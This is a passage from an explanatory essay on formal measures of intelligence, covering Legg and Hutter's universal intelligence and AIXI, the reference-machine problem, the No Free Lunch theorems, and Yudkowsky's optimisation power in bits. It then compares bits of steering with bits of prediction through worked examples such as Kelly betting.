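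When rewards are added up, which of two agents scores higher can depend on when the counting stops. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps, getting 0.2 at each, and then gets 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36. Their totals are equal after 640 steps, and after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

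A common solution is to discount later rewards, for example by giving each step's reward 95 percent of the weight of the previous step's. An agent that does this plans only about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter object that for any such limit, some task requires planning further ahead. They instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the balance between early and late rewards depends on how quickly rewards shrink in each environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent with policy π can expect in environment μ, and it lies between 0 and 1.

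Legg and Hutter include every such environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. An environment can involve chance, because a computer can calculate the odds of a coin toss without knowing the result. The environments can't all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them and any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity.

The weights come from description length. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. A string of a trillion zeros has a short description, because a few instructions can print it, whereas almost every random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The universal intelligence of π, written with the Greek letter upsilon,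 is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ.

### Why simpler environments count for more

Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10, and Legg and Hutter want a measure that also rewards agents, on average, for preferring the simpler pattern.

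Legg and Hutter say "on average" because good reasoning can fail. In another of their examples, someone points to each of twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive, despite reasoning less well.

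*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Occam's razor makes sense if the weights are probabilities, because Υ then estimates how well an agent would do in an unknown world if simpler worlds were more likely. It makes less sense if the weights are supposed to reflect which tasks matter. For example, a doctor should prefer the simplest diagnosis that fits the symptoms, but patients with complicated illnesses matter as much as other patients.

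The weights strongly affect specialists' scores. If chess took 1,000 bits to describe, playing it perfectly would add less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ to a score that runs from 0 to 1. Deep Blue does badly at nearly every other task, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that records which action has earned the best reward after each observation and usually repeats that action.

That is a reasonable judgment of Deep Blue's generality, but running a company or curing a disease also takes a long description, so any one such task adds almost nothing to the score. Because much of the brain is specialised for human senses, Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. A program could therefore score higher than people without surpassing them at any job that people do.

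### AIXI, the agent with the best average

AIXI is the hypothetical agent that gets the highest possible score. It combines a predictor with a planner. The predictor gives every computable environment a starting probability based on its weight, so simpler environments start out more probable. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the environments that made the observation likely and lower the others. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised this prediction method in the 1960s.

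Suppose an agent faces two levers and considers only two possibilities. The first, which takes 10 bits to describe, is that the left lever always gives a reward. The second, which takes 12 bits, is that the levers take turns giving a reward, starting with the left. The predictor initially treats the 10-bit possibility as four times as likely. The agent pulls the left lever and gets a reward, which fits both possibilities, so the odds stay at four to one. If it pulls the left lever again and gets nothing, only the 12-bit possibility remains.

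The planner considers every possible future, uses the predictor's probabilities to work out which action leads to the most reward in the long run, and takes that action. It repeats the calculation after each observation. Legg and Hutter illustrate the need for planning with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward immediately, while climbing gives none until the agent slides down. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times as much reward as resting for the same two steps, but an agent that maximizes only its next reward will stay at the bottom.

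AIXI uses the same calculation to decide when to explore. Genewein and colleagues explain that it tries something new when it expects the information to earn more reward later, not just because the result would be surprising.

No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every string. If one could, we could use it to write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose shortest description is longer than a billion bits. That program would be a description of the string far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. (If the program for calculating K were that long, we could use a larger number.) Υ is incomputable too, since it depends on the same weights.

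Even if we knew K, the planning would take far too much computation. With two possible actions and two possible results at each step, 50 steps can unfold in 4⁵⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰.

AIXI has the best average, but as the environments with the two doors showed, no policy can win in every environment. An agent that already assumes the levers give rewards in turn will beat AIXI if they do, because AIXI may waste a pull finding out. Genewein and colleagues add that a neural network built for a particular benchmark may beat AIXI on that benchmark. If both have the same training data, AIXI must eventually do better as the range of tasks widens. A test that required a win at every task would therefore exclude even AIXI, the theoretical limit of intelligence.

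Averaging over all computable tasks also leaves some tasks out. AIXI is incomputable, so an environment that contains another AIXI generally isn't included, and AIXI can't represent itself as part of the world it is planning for. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses both problems by using a class of environments that can contain such agents.

The definition is difficult to turn into a test for the same reason that AIXI is difficult to run. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, which means that more computation brings an estimate closer to the true value without ever reaching it. Legg and Hutter suggest generating many environments as random programs, testing the agent in each and weighting the results. They would replace K with a computable measure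 that also counts a program's running time.

By 2007 researchers had a usable test of this kind for prediction, the C-Test, in which people or machines continue sequences of measured complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j" continues with "m" and has a complexity of 9, while "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" continues with "g" and has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter report sensible results from people who took it, but the test measures only prediction, because the test-taker's actions don't affect what comes next.

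### How the reference machine can change the ranking

Suppose that agents X and Y face only two environments, a maze and a card game. The table shows their expected rewards and two possible totals:

| Agent | Maze | Card game | Total if the maze has weight 1/2 and the card game 1/4 | Total if the maze has weight 1/4 and the card game 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.475 |

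X leads by 0.6 in the maze and trails by 0.6 in the card game, so X has the higher total whenever the maze has more weight. Legg and Hutter's formula gives the maze more weight when its description is shorter than the card game's.

Which description is shorter depends on the language we use. A programming language with a built-in command for dealing cards can describe the card game in fewer bits than a language without one. Legg and Hutter measure description length on a reference machine, a theoretical computer that can run any program, and each such machine has its own language.

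Switching to another machine changes a description's length by at most the length of a translation program. For a string with a trillion bits of irregular detail, a 1,000-bit translator hardly matters. But weights are much more sensitive, because changing a description's length by only 10 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. In the table, the ranking reverses if the maze takes one bit more to describe and the card game one bit less.

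Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple, and they found that the ranking of their simplest example agents wasn't particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter proved how badly AIXI can perform with an unlucky choice of reference machine. They start with any policy that a computer can run, such as never doing anything. They then imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has such a short description that AIXI starts out almost certain that it is in such an environment.

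Suppose AIXI gives the trap a 99 percent chance. Departing from the policy then has an expected reward of at most about 1 percent of the maximum, so AIXI will do nothing as long as it expects idleness to earn more than that. Its observations can't lower the 99 percent, because the trap looks exactly like the ordinary world to an agent that never departs from the policy.

An AIXI built around such a machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses an ordinary one. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, we can also choose a reference machine for the measure that puts the policy's score as close to the maximum as we like. Another choice gives the original AIXI a score near 0, even though other agents can score nearly 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

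The example of the two doors gives a simpler reason to expect the ranking of agents to depend on the choice of reference machine. If two agents behave differently, each outscores the other in some environment, and some reference machine gives that environment enough weight to put that agent ahead overall.

The choice of reference machine matters much less for prediction alone. Solomonoff's predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a computer can generate without using chance, and changing the reference machine changes that limit by a fixed amount, though the amount may be large. The predictor sees the next digit whether or not it guessed correctly, so evidence eventually corrects a bad starting point. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If AIXI wrongly expects an action to lead to a trap, it may never take that action and so never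 learn that the trap doesn't exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar contrast between prediction, where good minds converge, and steering, where they needn't because their goals can differ. Leike and Hutter show that even two agents with the same goal and the same ideal method of reasoning can behave completely differently if they start with different assumptions.

Leike and Hutter agree that their reference machines are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine that could be used to exclude unnatural ones. An earlier attempt tried to identify the most natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Requiring a short translator from a standard machine doesn't help much either, because ordinary programs need only about seven extra bits to run on the rigged machine in the 99 percent example, and someone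 would still have to choose the standard.

The measure can still be useful, since people may agree that some machines are absurd and find that two agents rank in the same order under all the others. But agreeing on which machines are absurd requires judging which environments deserve weight, and the formula was meant to make that judgment unnecessary.

### What the No Free Lunch theorems assume

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, rejects the whole project as infeasible. Its argument relies partly on the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. Roughly, the theorems state that no learning or search method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

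For example, suppose a predictor has seen 0, 0 in a sequence of zeros and ones and must guess the next digit. If every sequence is equally likely, then 0, 0, 0 is as likely as 0, 0, 1. A rule that repeats the last digit and a rule that changes it are therefore each right half the time. Seeing a thousand zeros wouldn't help, because the next digit would still be equally likely to be 0 or 1.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes the same point using the colour of the sky. If every possible history of sky colours is equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies gives us no reason to expect blue tomorrow rather than green. Nobody accepts that conclusion, because we don't think all histories are equally likely.

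Nearly all the worlds in such an average look like random noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives an upper bound on how common patterns are. If every string of a given length is equally likely, the chance that some program can describe the one we draw in at least k fewer bits than its length is at most 2^(1−k). For k = 20, that is about one in 524,000. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls it "misguided" to assume in real situations that any observation is equally possible at any point.

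Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure because it doesn't give all environments equal weight. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) explains that their weights favour environments with patterns, without favouring any particular kind of pattern. AIXI can therefore do better on average than an agent that acts at random.

This reply refutes the claim that the theorems rule out universal intelligence. But the theorems do support Goldfeder and colleagues' weaker claim that doing better than chance requires assumptions about which problems will come up. Legg and Hutter make such assumptions when they favour simple environments and when they choose a reference machine.

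Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that, because energy is finite, a system that uses it on a few tasks should beat one that spreads the same amount over infinitely many, since each task's share would shrink to nothing. This would be decisive if every task needed its own share. But learning to read or do arithmetic helps with countless tasks at once, and an agent can get a high average without doing well at every task. If the weights were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten tasks would have 99.9 percent of the total weight.

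Leike and Hutter prove something similar for their version of the measure, which discounts later rewards. A policy that copies AIXI for long enough and then repeats any one action can score as close to AIXI as we like. In principle, a computer could run that policy from a finite table of moves, so finite systems can come arbitrarily close to the top of the scale. But the proof doesn't provide a way to build such a system, because the table would be enormous and nobody has a general method for filling it in.

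A measure doesn't need a reachable maximum. No car can travel at the speed of light, but we can still say which of two cars is faster. Legg and Hutter deliberately ignore how much computing an agent uses because, they argue, we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that builders can't ignore how much computing an agent needs, and that planning can become impossibly slow in the worst case. These are good reasons not to try to build AIXI, but they don't make the scale incoherent.

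### The dispute over human generality

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that human generality is an illusion, which persists because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest chess player in history but plays badly by the standards of an ordinary computer. We call him good at chess only because we compare him with other people.

LeCun, a Turing Award winner, had made the argument more bluntly on a podcast, calling the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied in a December 2025 post that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning to solve. But he argued that brains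 and the large AI models called foundation models are approximately Turing machines, theoretical computers that can run any program, and so can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this misses the point even if brains are approximately Turing machines, because people with limited memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

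They are right that the Turing-machine standard is too weak. A cheap computer with unlimited memory and time could solve a great many problems by trying every possible program until one worked, but few people would call it intelligent. Legg and Hutter similarly observe that solving a problem in the very long run may not take much intelligence. Their measure requires an agent to learn quickly, because slower learners usually collect less reward.

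But Hassabis is right that a mind can be general without being universal. *Response to Blake Richards* distinguishes "general" meaning "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", from "general" as in a mathematical proof that covers every case. One snowstorm doesn't refute the remark about Boston. Likewise, people are general in the everyday sense because they can learn medicine, plumbing and Finnish, even though they can't echolocate. Carlsen's weakness relative to a computer shows that chess can be played much better than humans play it, but not that people can learn only a few things.

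Superintelligence as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it only has to surpass people, so even a proof that universal intelligence was impossible wouldn't rule it out.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure this intelligence by how fast the system acquires new skills.

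This changes the requirement from performing well immediately to learning to perform well, which is an advantage because no examiner could test every skill and new ones keep appearing. But the definition still includes the word "any", and read strictly it is impossible to meet, because no system can learn to outperform a careful adult at tic-tac-toe.

Measuring how fast a system learns also requires weighting the tasks. Suppose one system learns Finnish in a day and chess in a month, and another does the reverse. To say which adapts faster overall, we have to decide how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", which excludes endlessly many pointless ones. They acknowledge that they haven't defined utility precisely, mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities, and leave the choice to others.

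Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. They point out that training one model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each, and expect a specialist to beat a generalist of the same size. But they allow that a system could match the specialists by containing specialised parts and sending each task to the right one. Such a system would be as general as a single mind with the same abilities, so a definition based on what a system can do, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's, would count both. The argument for specialisation is therefore mostly about how to build a very capable system.

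### Limiting the average to tasks of human interest

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the universal measure only as an informal guide. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest focusing the average on tasks of "current and future human interest", either by excluding all other tasks or by giving them less weight.

Excluding the other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. AIXI gets the highest possible average score for one particular set of environments and weights. If we remove most of the environments, an agent that never considers them can do better than AIXI, because it doesn't spend time checking whether it is in one of them. The restricted measure might still be more useful for comparing real systems.

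Reducing the weight of the other tasks is less drastic. Suppose nobody cares about the maze in the earlier table, so we cut its weight from 1/2 to 1/20 and leave the card game at 1/4. X's total falls to 0.095 and Y's to 0.215, so Y now leads. Every environment still has some weight, and a version of AIXI that used the new weights would again have the best average. Genewein and colleagues note that choosing a different reference machine could have a similar effect, since a machine that describes human concerns briefly also gives them more weight. They suggest that developers might do this in practice by training a system on as much data as possible from sources that people find interesting.

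Either way, the measure loses the independence from human concerns that Legg and Hutter claimed for it. As with Bostrom's "domains of interest", someone also has to decide whose interests count. The list is even harder to write if it includes future interests. An examiner in 1900 would not have thought to include computer programming, and if machines become much more capable than people, they may influence what people become interested in next.

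## Yudkowsky's measure of steering in bits, and whether it can be added to prediction

Legg and Hutter put prediction and steering on one scale by taking a weighted average of rewards. A year later, Yudkowsky proposed a measure of steering that uses neither rewards nor weights. His measure is in bits, and the log score for predictions can be too, which raises the question of whether the two can be added.

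Yudkowsky sets out the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). We rank every possible outcome by how much the agent wants it. We then ask how likely it is that an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would have come about without any steering, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

optimisation power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good, without steering).

If all outcomes are equally likely without steering, this probability is the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. An outcome in the best half scores 1 bit, and one in the best 1/1024 scores 10 bits. Someone who wants five books in alphabetical order and arranges them that way has achieved one of 120 possible orders, which scores 6.9 bits. Doing the same with ten books scores 21.8 bits.

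In *Optimization*, an essay from earlier the same year, Yudkowsky applies the idea to a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a vehicle, and most rearrangements of the air conditioner's parts alone would leave the car without air conditioning. The Corolla therefore scores a huge number of bits, even though better cars are possible.

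The measure uses only the order of each agent's preferences, so we can compare agents that want different things by how far up its own ranking each one gets. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so the number of bits alone doesn't measure it. A mind also has to work in many domains without wasting resources.

### What would have happened without steering

The score depends on the default, meaning how likely each outcome would be if nobody were steering. Suppose a program has to display the smallest number it can, and it displays zero. If every number is equally likely by default, the program scores 33 bits on a ten-digit screen and 66 bits on a twenty-digit screen, although it does the same easy thing both times. Similarly, the Corolla's score is much higher if the default is randomly arranged atoms than if it is randomly arranged car parts.

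*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several attempts to improve on Yudkowsky's measure. One commenter imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but their scores are vastly different. The commenter adds that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that finding default probabilities that reflect this is nearly the whole problem of explaining what makes a task hard.

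Yudkowsky thinks people tend to use themselves as the default. A solution that is obvious to us seems likely to turn up anyway, so we give little credit for it, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He offers this as one reason people said AI had made no progress.

We could deliberately use human performance as the default, which would give a unit for the "much" in "much more capable than any human". A result that one person in a million could match would score about 20 bits. But with about eight billion people alive, the highest finite score would be about 33 bits. Any result that nobody could match would have a default probability of zero and an infinite score, so the scale couldn't show whether a machine was slightly or vastly better than the best person.

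We also need to know what the agent wants. If 30 coin tosses give a jumbled sequence of heads and tails, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and had achieved 30 bits of steering. Yudkowsky answers that we should credit a system with a goal only if doing so shortens our total description of what happens. Describing this goal takes as long as describing the tosses, so assuming it doesn't shorten the description.

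### Rare outcomes and difficult ones

A rare outcome can be easy to produce. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compares two tasks that each require a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string has to be a music file that sounds good. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though composing a good song is much harder than writing the few lines of code needed to produce alternating digits.

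Yudkowsky replies that the alternating task looks easy because we immediately see a short program for it. It would be the harder task for someone who tried strings at random and learned only whether each had passed. This defence of the measure is consistent, but it means that the bits measure how rare a success is, not how much intelligence it takes. He says that our sense of what is impressive has to be built from optimisation power in some more complicated way.

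A related problem is that resources can make up for a lack of intelligence. A foolish rich person can get a better house than a clever poor one. A commenter on *Optimization* also points out that trying everything is usually the best method if we ignore time and computing power. Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. By this measure, evolution is stupid by human standards even though it produced butterflies, because it needed billions of years and an entire planet.

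The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing bits by computation makes little sense, and Yudkowsky largely agreed. Yudkowsky imagines one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but the second is probably much better designed, because it hits a target a trillion times smaller with only twice the computation. Finding a 40-bit outcome by random search takes about 2⁴⁰ attempts, or a trillion, while finding an 80-bit outcome takes about 2⁸⁰, or a trillion trillion.

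Hanson would instead use a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on all its inputs. We could then ask how much output rises with a little more time, memory or skill. Yudkowsky doubts that this would work for a whole mind, because someone still has to value the outputs. Two copies of an essay are worth about as much as one, and market prices only reflect the judgment of whoever sets them.

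Yudkowsky concludes that he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This is close to dominance, and it does not rank two minds when one does better with little computing power and the other does better with a lot.

### Rankings without amounts

The measure uses only the order of preferences, which makes it robust but discards information an agent needs. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of three outcomes. This seems a greater success if that outcome is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but both cases get the same score.

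The problem gets worse when the result is uncertain. Suppose an agent values three outcomes at 0, 9 and 10, and the three are equally likely by default. The best outcome scores 1.58 bits, the middle one 0.58 and the worst 0.

| Plan | Average value | Average optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly get the middle outcome | 9 | 0.58 bits |
| Even chance of the best or the worst | 5 | 0.79 bits |

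The gamble is a much worse plan, but it scores higher. Even an agent that does nothing gets a positive score on average, about 1.44 bits when there are many equally likely outcomes.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another. It measures each outcome's value from the worst one, then calculates the fraction of the default's expected value that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 1, 2 and 5. The best supplies 5/8 of the total, so it scores 0.68 bits. If we add an outcome worth −1,000 that never happens, the four values measured from the new worst outcome become 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,005. The best now supplies about a quarter of the total and scores 2.0 bits. By the post's own definition, such additions push the score towards Yudkowsky's original figure,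 which is 2 bits here, and not towards zero as the post says. A disaster that has no chance of happening shouldn't change the score in either direction.

We might want a better measure to ignore the arbitrary scale of utilities and give zero to a plan no better than the default. It should also rise whenever expected utility rises, and score a gamble as the average of the scores of its possible results. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, any such measure is expected utility, shifted so that the default scores zero and stated in whatever unit we choose, so it would no longer have any special connection with bits.

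The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has suggested dropping the last requirement. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well as the agent's plan. The size is calculated as relative entropy, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. An agent that wants a coin to land heads, and raises the chance from 50 to 80 percent, scores 0.32 bits. Relative entropy depends on which set of probabilities comes first, and the reverse order gives 0.28 bits. In Garrabrant's order, an agent that makes heads certain has an infinite score.

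*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) notes a further problem with outcomes that unfold over time. If we can only rank the states a system passes through, we can't add up or average its performance. We can judge the system by its worst state, its median state or some other point in the ranking, but that choice is another free parameter. If we use the worst state, the best agent is the one whose worst state ranks highest, whatever it achieves the rest of the time.

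Bits of steering don't even add up reliably across two tasks. Suppose someone rolls two dice, wants the highest total and gets two fives. Each die has a one in three chance of landing on five or better, so each scores 1.58 bits, or 3.17 together. But six of the 36 possible rolls total at least 10, so the pair scored as a whole gets only 2.58 bits. The scores differ because a six and a four would have been just as good as two fives, but a four counts as a worse result when the dice are scored separately. The log score was attractive because its total doesn't depend on how an examiner divides up the questions, whereas total optimisation power can change with how the tasks are divided.

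### Betting, where the bits match

In at least one activity, gambling, one bit of prediction yields exactly one bit of success. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, showed in 1956 how a gambler can use better probability estimates to make their money grow as fast as possible over the long run.

Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on a series of events, so that a winning stake pays back double. A gambler correctly believes that each event has an 80 percent chance. Under Kelly's method, she puts 80 percent of her money on the event and 20 percent against it. If it happens, $100 becomes $160, and if it doesn't, $100 becomes $40. In doublings, her money changes by

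log₂ 1.6 = 0.678 or log₂ 0.4 = −1.322.

These are also the differences between her log score and that of someone who gives every event a 50 percent chance, since log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.678 when she wins and log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.322 when she loses. If she wins eight bets out of ten, she gains an average of 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322, or 0.278 bits per bet, and her $100 becomes about $687.

The match holds in general. Suppose the gambler gives the actual result a probability q, and the bookmaker's odds imply a probability r and include no profit margin. Her money is then multiplied by q/r, and the logarithm of q/r is her log score minus the bookmaker's.

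Optimisation power also gives the same figure over a long series of bets. The default here is a gambler who stakes money in the same proportions but picks the favoured side by tossing a coin. A gambler who wins more bets ends up with more money, so we can rank outcomes by the number of wins.

| Bets | Wins | Chance that the coin-tosser wins as many | Optimisation power | Per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
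| 10 | 8 | 1 in 18 | 4.2 bits | 0.419 |
| 100 | 80 | 1 in 1.8 billion | 30.7 bits | 0.307 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1 in 10⁸⁵ | 282.6 bits | 0.283 |

The figure per bet keeps falling towards 0.278 as the series gets longer.

This agreement depends on the gambler's goal. If she wanted the highest average wealth, she should stake everything on the favoured side each time. After ten bets her average wealth would be 110 times what she started with, compared with 22 times under Kelly's method, but she would have an 89 percent chance of losing everything. Her forecasts would be just as good, but 0.278 bits would no longer describe what they were worth to her.

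We shouldn't add bits of prediction to bits of steering, even when the two amounts are equal. The gambler has 0.278 bits of prediction per bet and, in the long run, 0.278 bits of steering. Her money grows because her forecasts are good, so a total of 0.556 bits would count the same skill twice.

### How much looking can add to control

A theorem about control gives a second link between information and steering. In 2000 the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit on how much a controller can reduce uncertainty about a system's final state:

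reduction with observation ≤ largest reduction without observation + information observed.

A coin in a box is equally likely to be showing heads or tails, and a person can only turn it over or leave it alone. Without looking, the person can't make either side more likely. If they look, they gain one bit of information and can turn the coin over whenever it shows tails. The coin then always ends up showing heads, so they have used one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty.

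If the glass is frosted and the person sees the correct side only 80 percent of the time, looking gives 0.278 bits of information. If the person then turns the coin over whenever it seems to show tails, it ends up heads 80 percent of the time, which reduces the uncertainty about its final side by the same amount.

The theorem sets an upper limit on how much looking can help, and the actual gain can be smaller. For example, a person who can pick up the coin and put it down heads up removes the whole bit of uncertainty without looking, so looking adds nothing.

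The theorem also doesn't depend on what the person wants. Someone who wanted heads but reliably produced tails would remove as much uncertainty as someone who reliably produced heads. For a person who wants heads, heads scores 1 bit of optimisation power and tails scores 0. The average score is 0.5 bits without looking, 0.8 through frosted glass and 1 through clear glass. Looking therefore adds 0.3 bits through frosted glass and 0.5 through clear glass, whereas Touchette and Lloyd's measure gives 0.278 and 1.

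### When one bit buys ten

The difference can be much larger. Suppose an agent has two buttons and doesn't know which is which. One leads to an outcome so good that it would have had about a one-in-a-million chance by default, which scores 20 bits. The other leads to the worst possible outcome, which scores 0. Then someone tells the agent which button is which.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
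| Chance of success | 1/2 | 1 | doubles |
| Log score for which button is good | −1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Average optimisation power | 10 | 20 | 10 bits |
| Logarithm of how far the chance of success exceeds the default | 19 | 20 | 1 bit |

The two measures of steering in the table differ only in the order of calculation. Average optimisation power takes the logarithm for each outcome and then averages. The last row averages first, by working out the chance of success, and then takes the logarithm. One bit of prediction adds one bit of steering by the last row's measure. It adds ten bits by average optimisation power, and would add twenty if the good outcome scored 40 bits.

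Neither calculation is clearly right. The logarithm of the chance of success gives 19 of the possible 20 bits to an agent with equal chances of triumph and disaster, which seems far too generous. Average optimisation power gives that agent 10 bits, which seems more sensible, but it values the triumph by how rare it is, not by how much the agent wants it. To choose between them, we would need to know how much better the triumph is than the disaster, which a ranking of outcomes doesn't include.

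The figure of 20 bits assumes a default in which nobody comes near the buttons. Since the agent is already standing in front of them, the default could instead be a random press. The good outcome then scores only 1 bit, and learning which button is which raises the average score from 0.5 bits to 1. A random press is a reasonable default for judging the agent's choice, but the first default makes more sense for judging the agent's effect on the world. The exchange rate therefore depends on the default as well as on the average.

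### Turning steering into prediction

If steering were a form of prediction, or prediction a form of steering, we could add the two without an exchange rate. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses a mathematical version of this idea by John Wentworth, who turns an agent's goal into an imaginary forecast. The forecast gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2ᵘ, where u is the outcome's utility. An agent that raises its expected utility by one unit then raises the forecast's expected log score by one bit.

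Steering then means making the forecast come true, but the number of bits depends on the arbitrary scale of the utilities. If the worse of two outcomes has utility 0 and the better has utility 1, the forecast gives them probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and moving from the worse to the better gains one bit. If we multiply the utilities by ten, the agent makes the same choices, but the probabilities become 1/1025 and 1024/1025, and the same move gains ten bits.

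Some researchers define intelligence as prediction. In one version of this view, the brain's main job is to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what happens, and it can do this by acting as well as by learning. For example, a student who expects to reach class on time but sees halfway there that she is late can close the gap by running.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares the definition of intelligence as prediction with five others and finds it promising but incomplete. If two people both predict rain and only one takes an umbrella, the definition counts them as equally intelligent, even if their days turn out differently. It can explain how a student knows she will be late, but not why she should run. It would also count a weather-forecasting system as intelligent.

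The student correctly predicts that she will be late if she keeps walking, and she should give up that forecast if the evidence changes. Her goal is to arrive on time, and she should keep it even if the evidence changes. A defender could call the goal a prediction that she acts to make true, but it would still differ from the forecast in how she should respond to evidence.

Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction. The second part, which he calls gainability, includes thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. He allows that someone who predicts badly may still be highly intelligent because they think of more things to try. Adding gainability is sensible, but it makes steering a separate ability again and doesn't settle how to weigh accuracy against benefit.

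The most ambitious reduction concerns AIXI, the ideal agent that combines a predictor with a planner. Genewein and colleagues report that recent work can, in principle, move most of AIXI's computation into the predictor. One way is to have the agent predict its own future actions as well as the world's responses. It then only has to compare the actions available now, using its predictions of what would follow each one, instead of searching through every possible plan.

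This matters for building AI because developers already know how to train very large predictors. Genewein and colleagues think it gives some theoretical support to the current approach of training a model to predict internet text and then adding planning on top. They say it is an open question how far existing systems have learned to make decisions well.

But the last step is still steering, however small it becomes. Suppose two agents share the same perfect predictor of what follows each chess move. Both want to win, but the first picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning and the second picks a move at random. If both answer the same questions about what each move would lead to, they get the same log score, but the first wins far more games. So skill at steering can't be calculated from the log score alone, even when the agents differ by only one line of code.

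### Turning prediction into steering

Conversely, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good prediction requires steering, because a forecaster has to choose experiments and decide what to think about. We can measure this kind of steering in bits of prediction. Suppose someone is thinking of one of 1,024 objects, each equally likely, and a player may ask ten yes-or-no questions. A player who halves the possibilities with each question identifies the object and gains 10 bits. A player who asks about one object at a time ("Is it the stapler?") gains about 0.11 bits on average from all ten questions.

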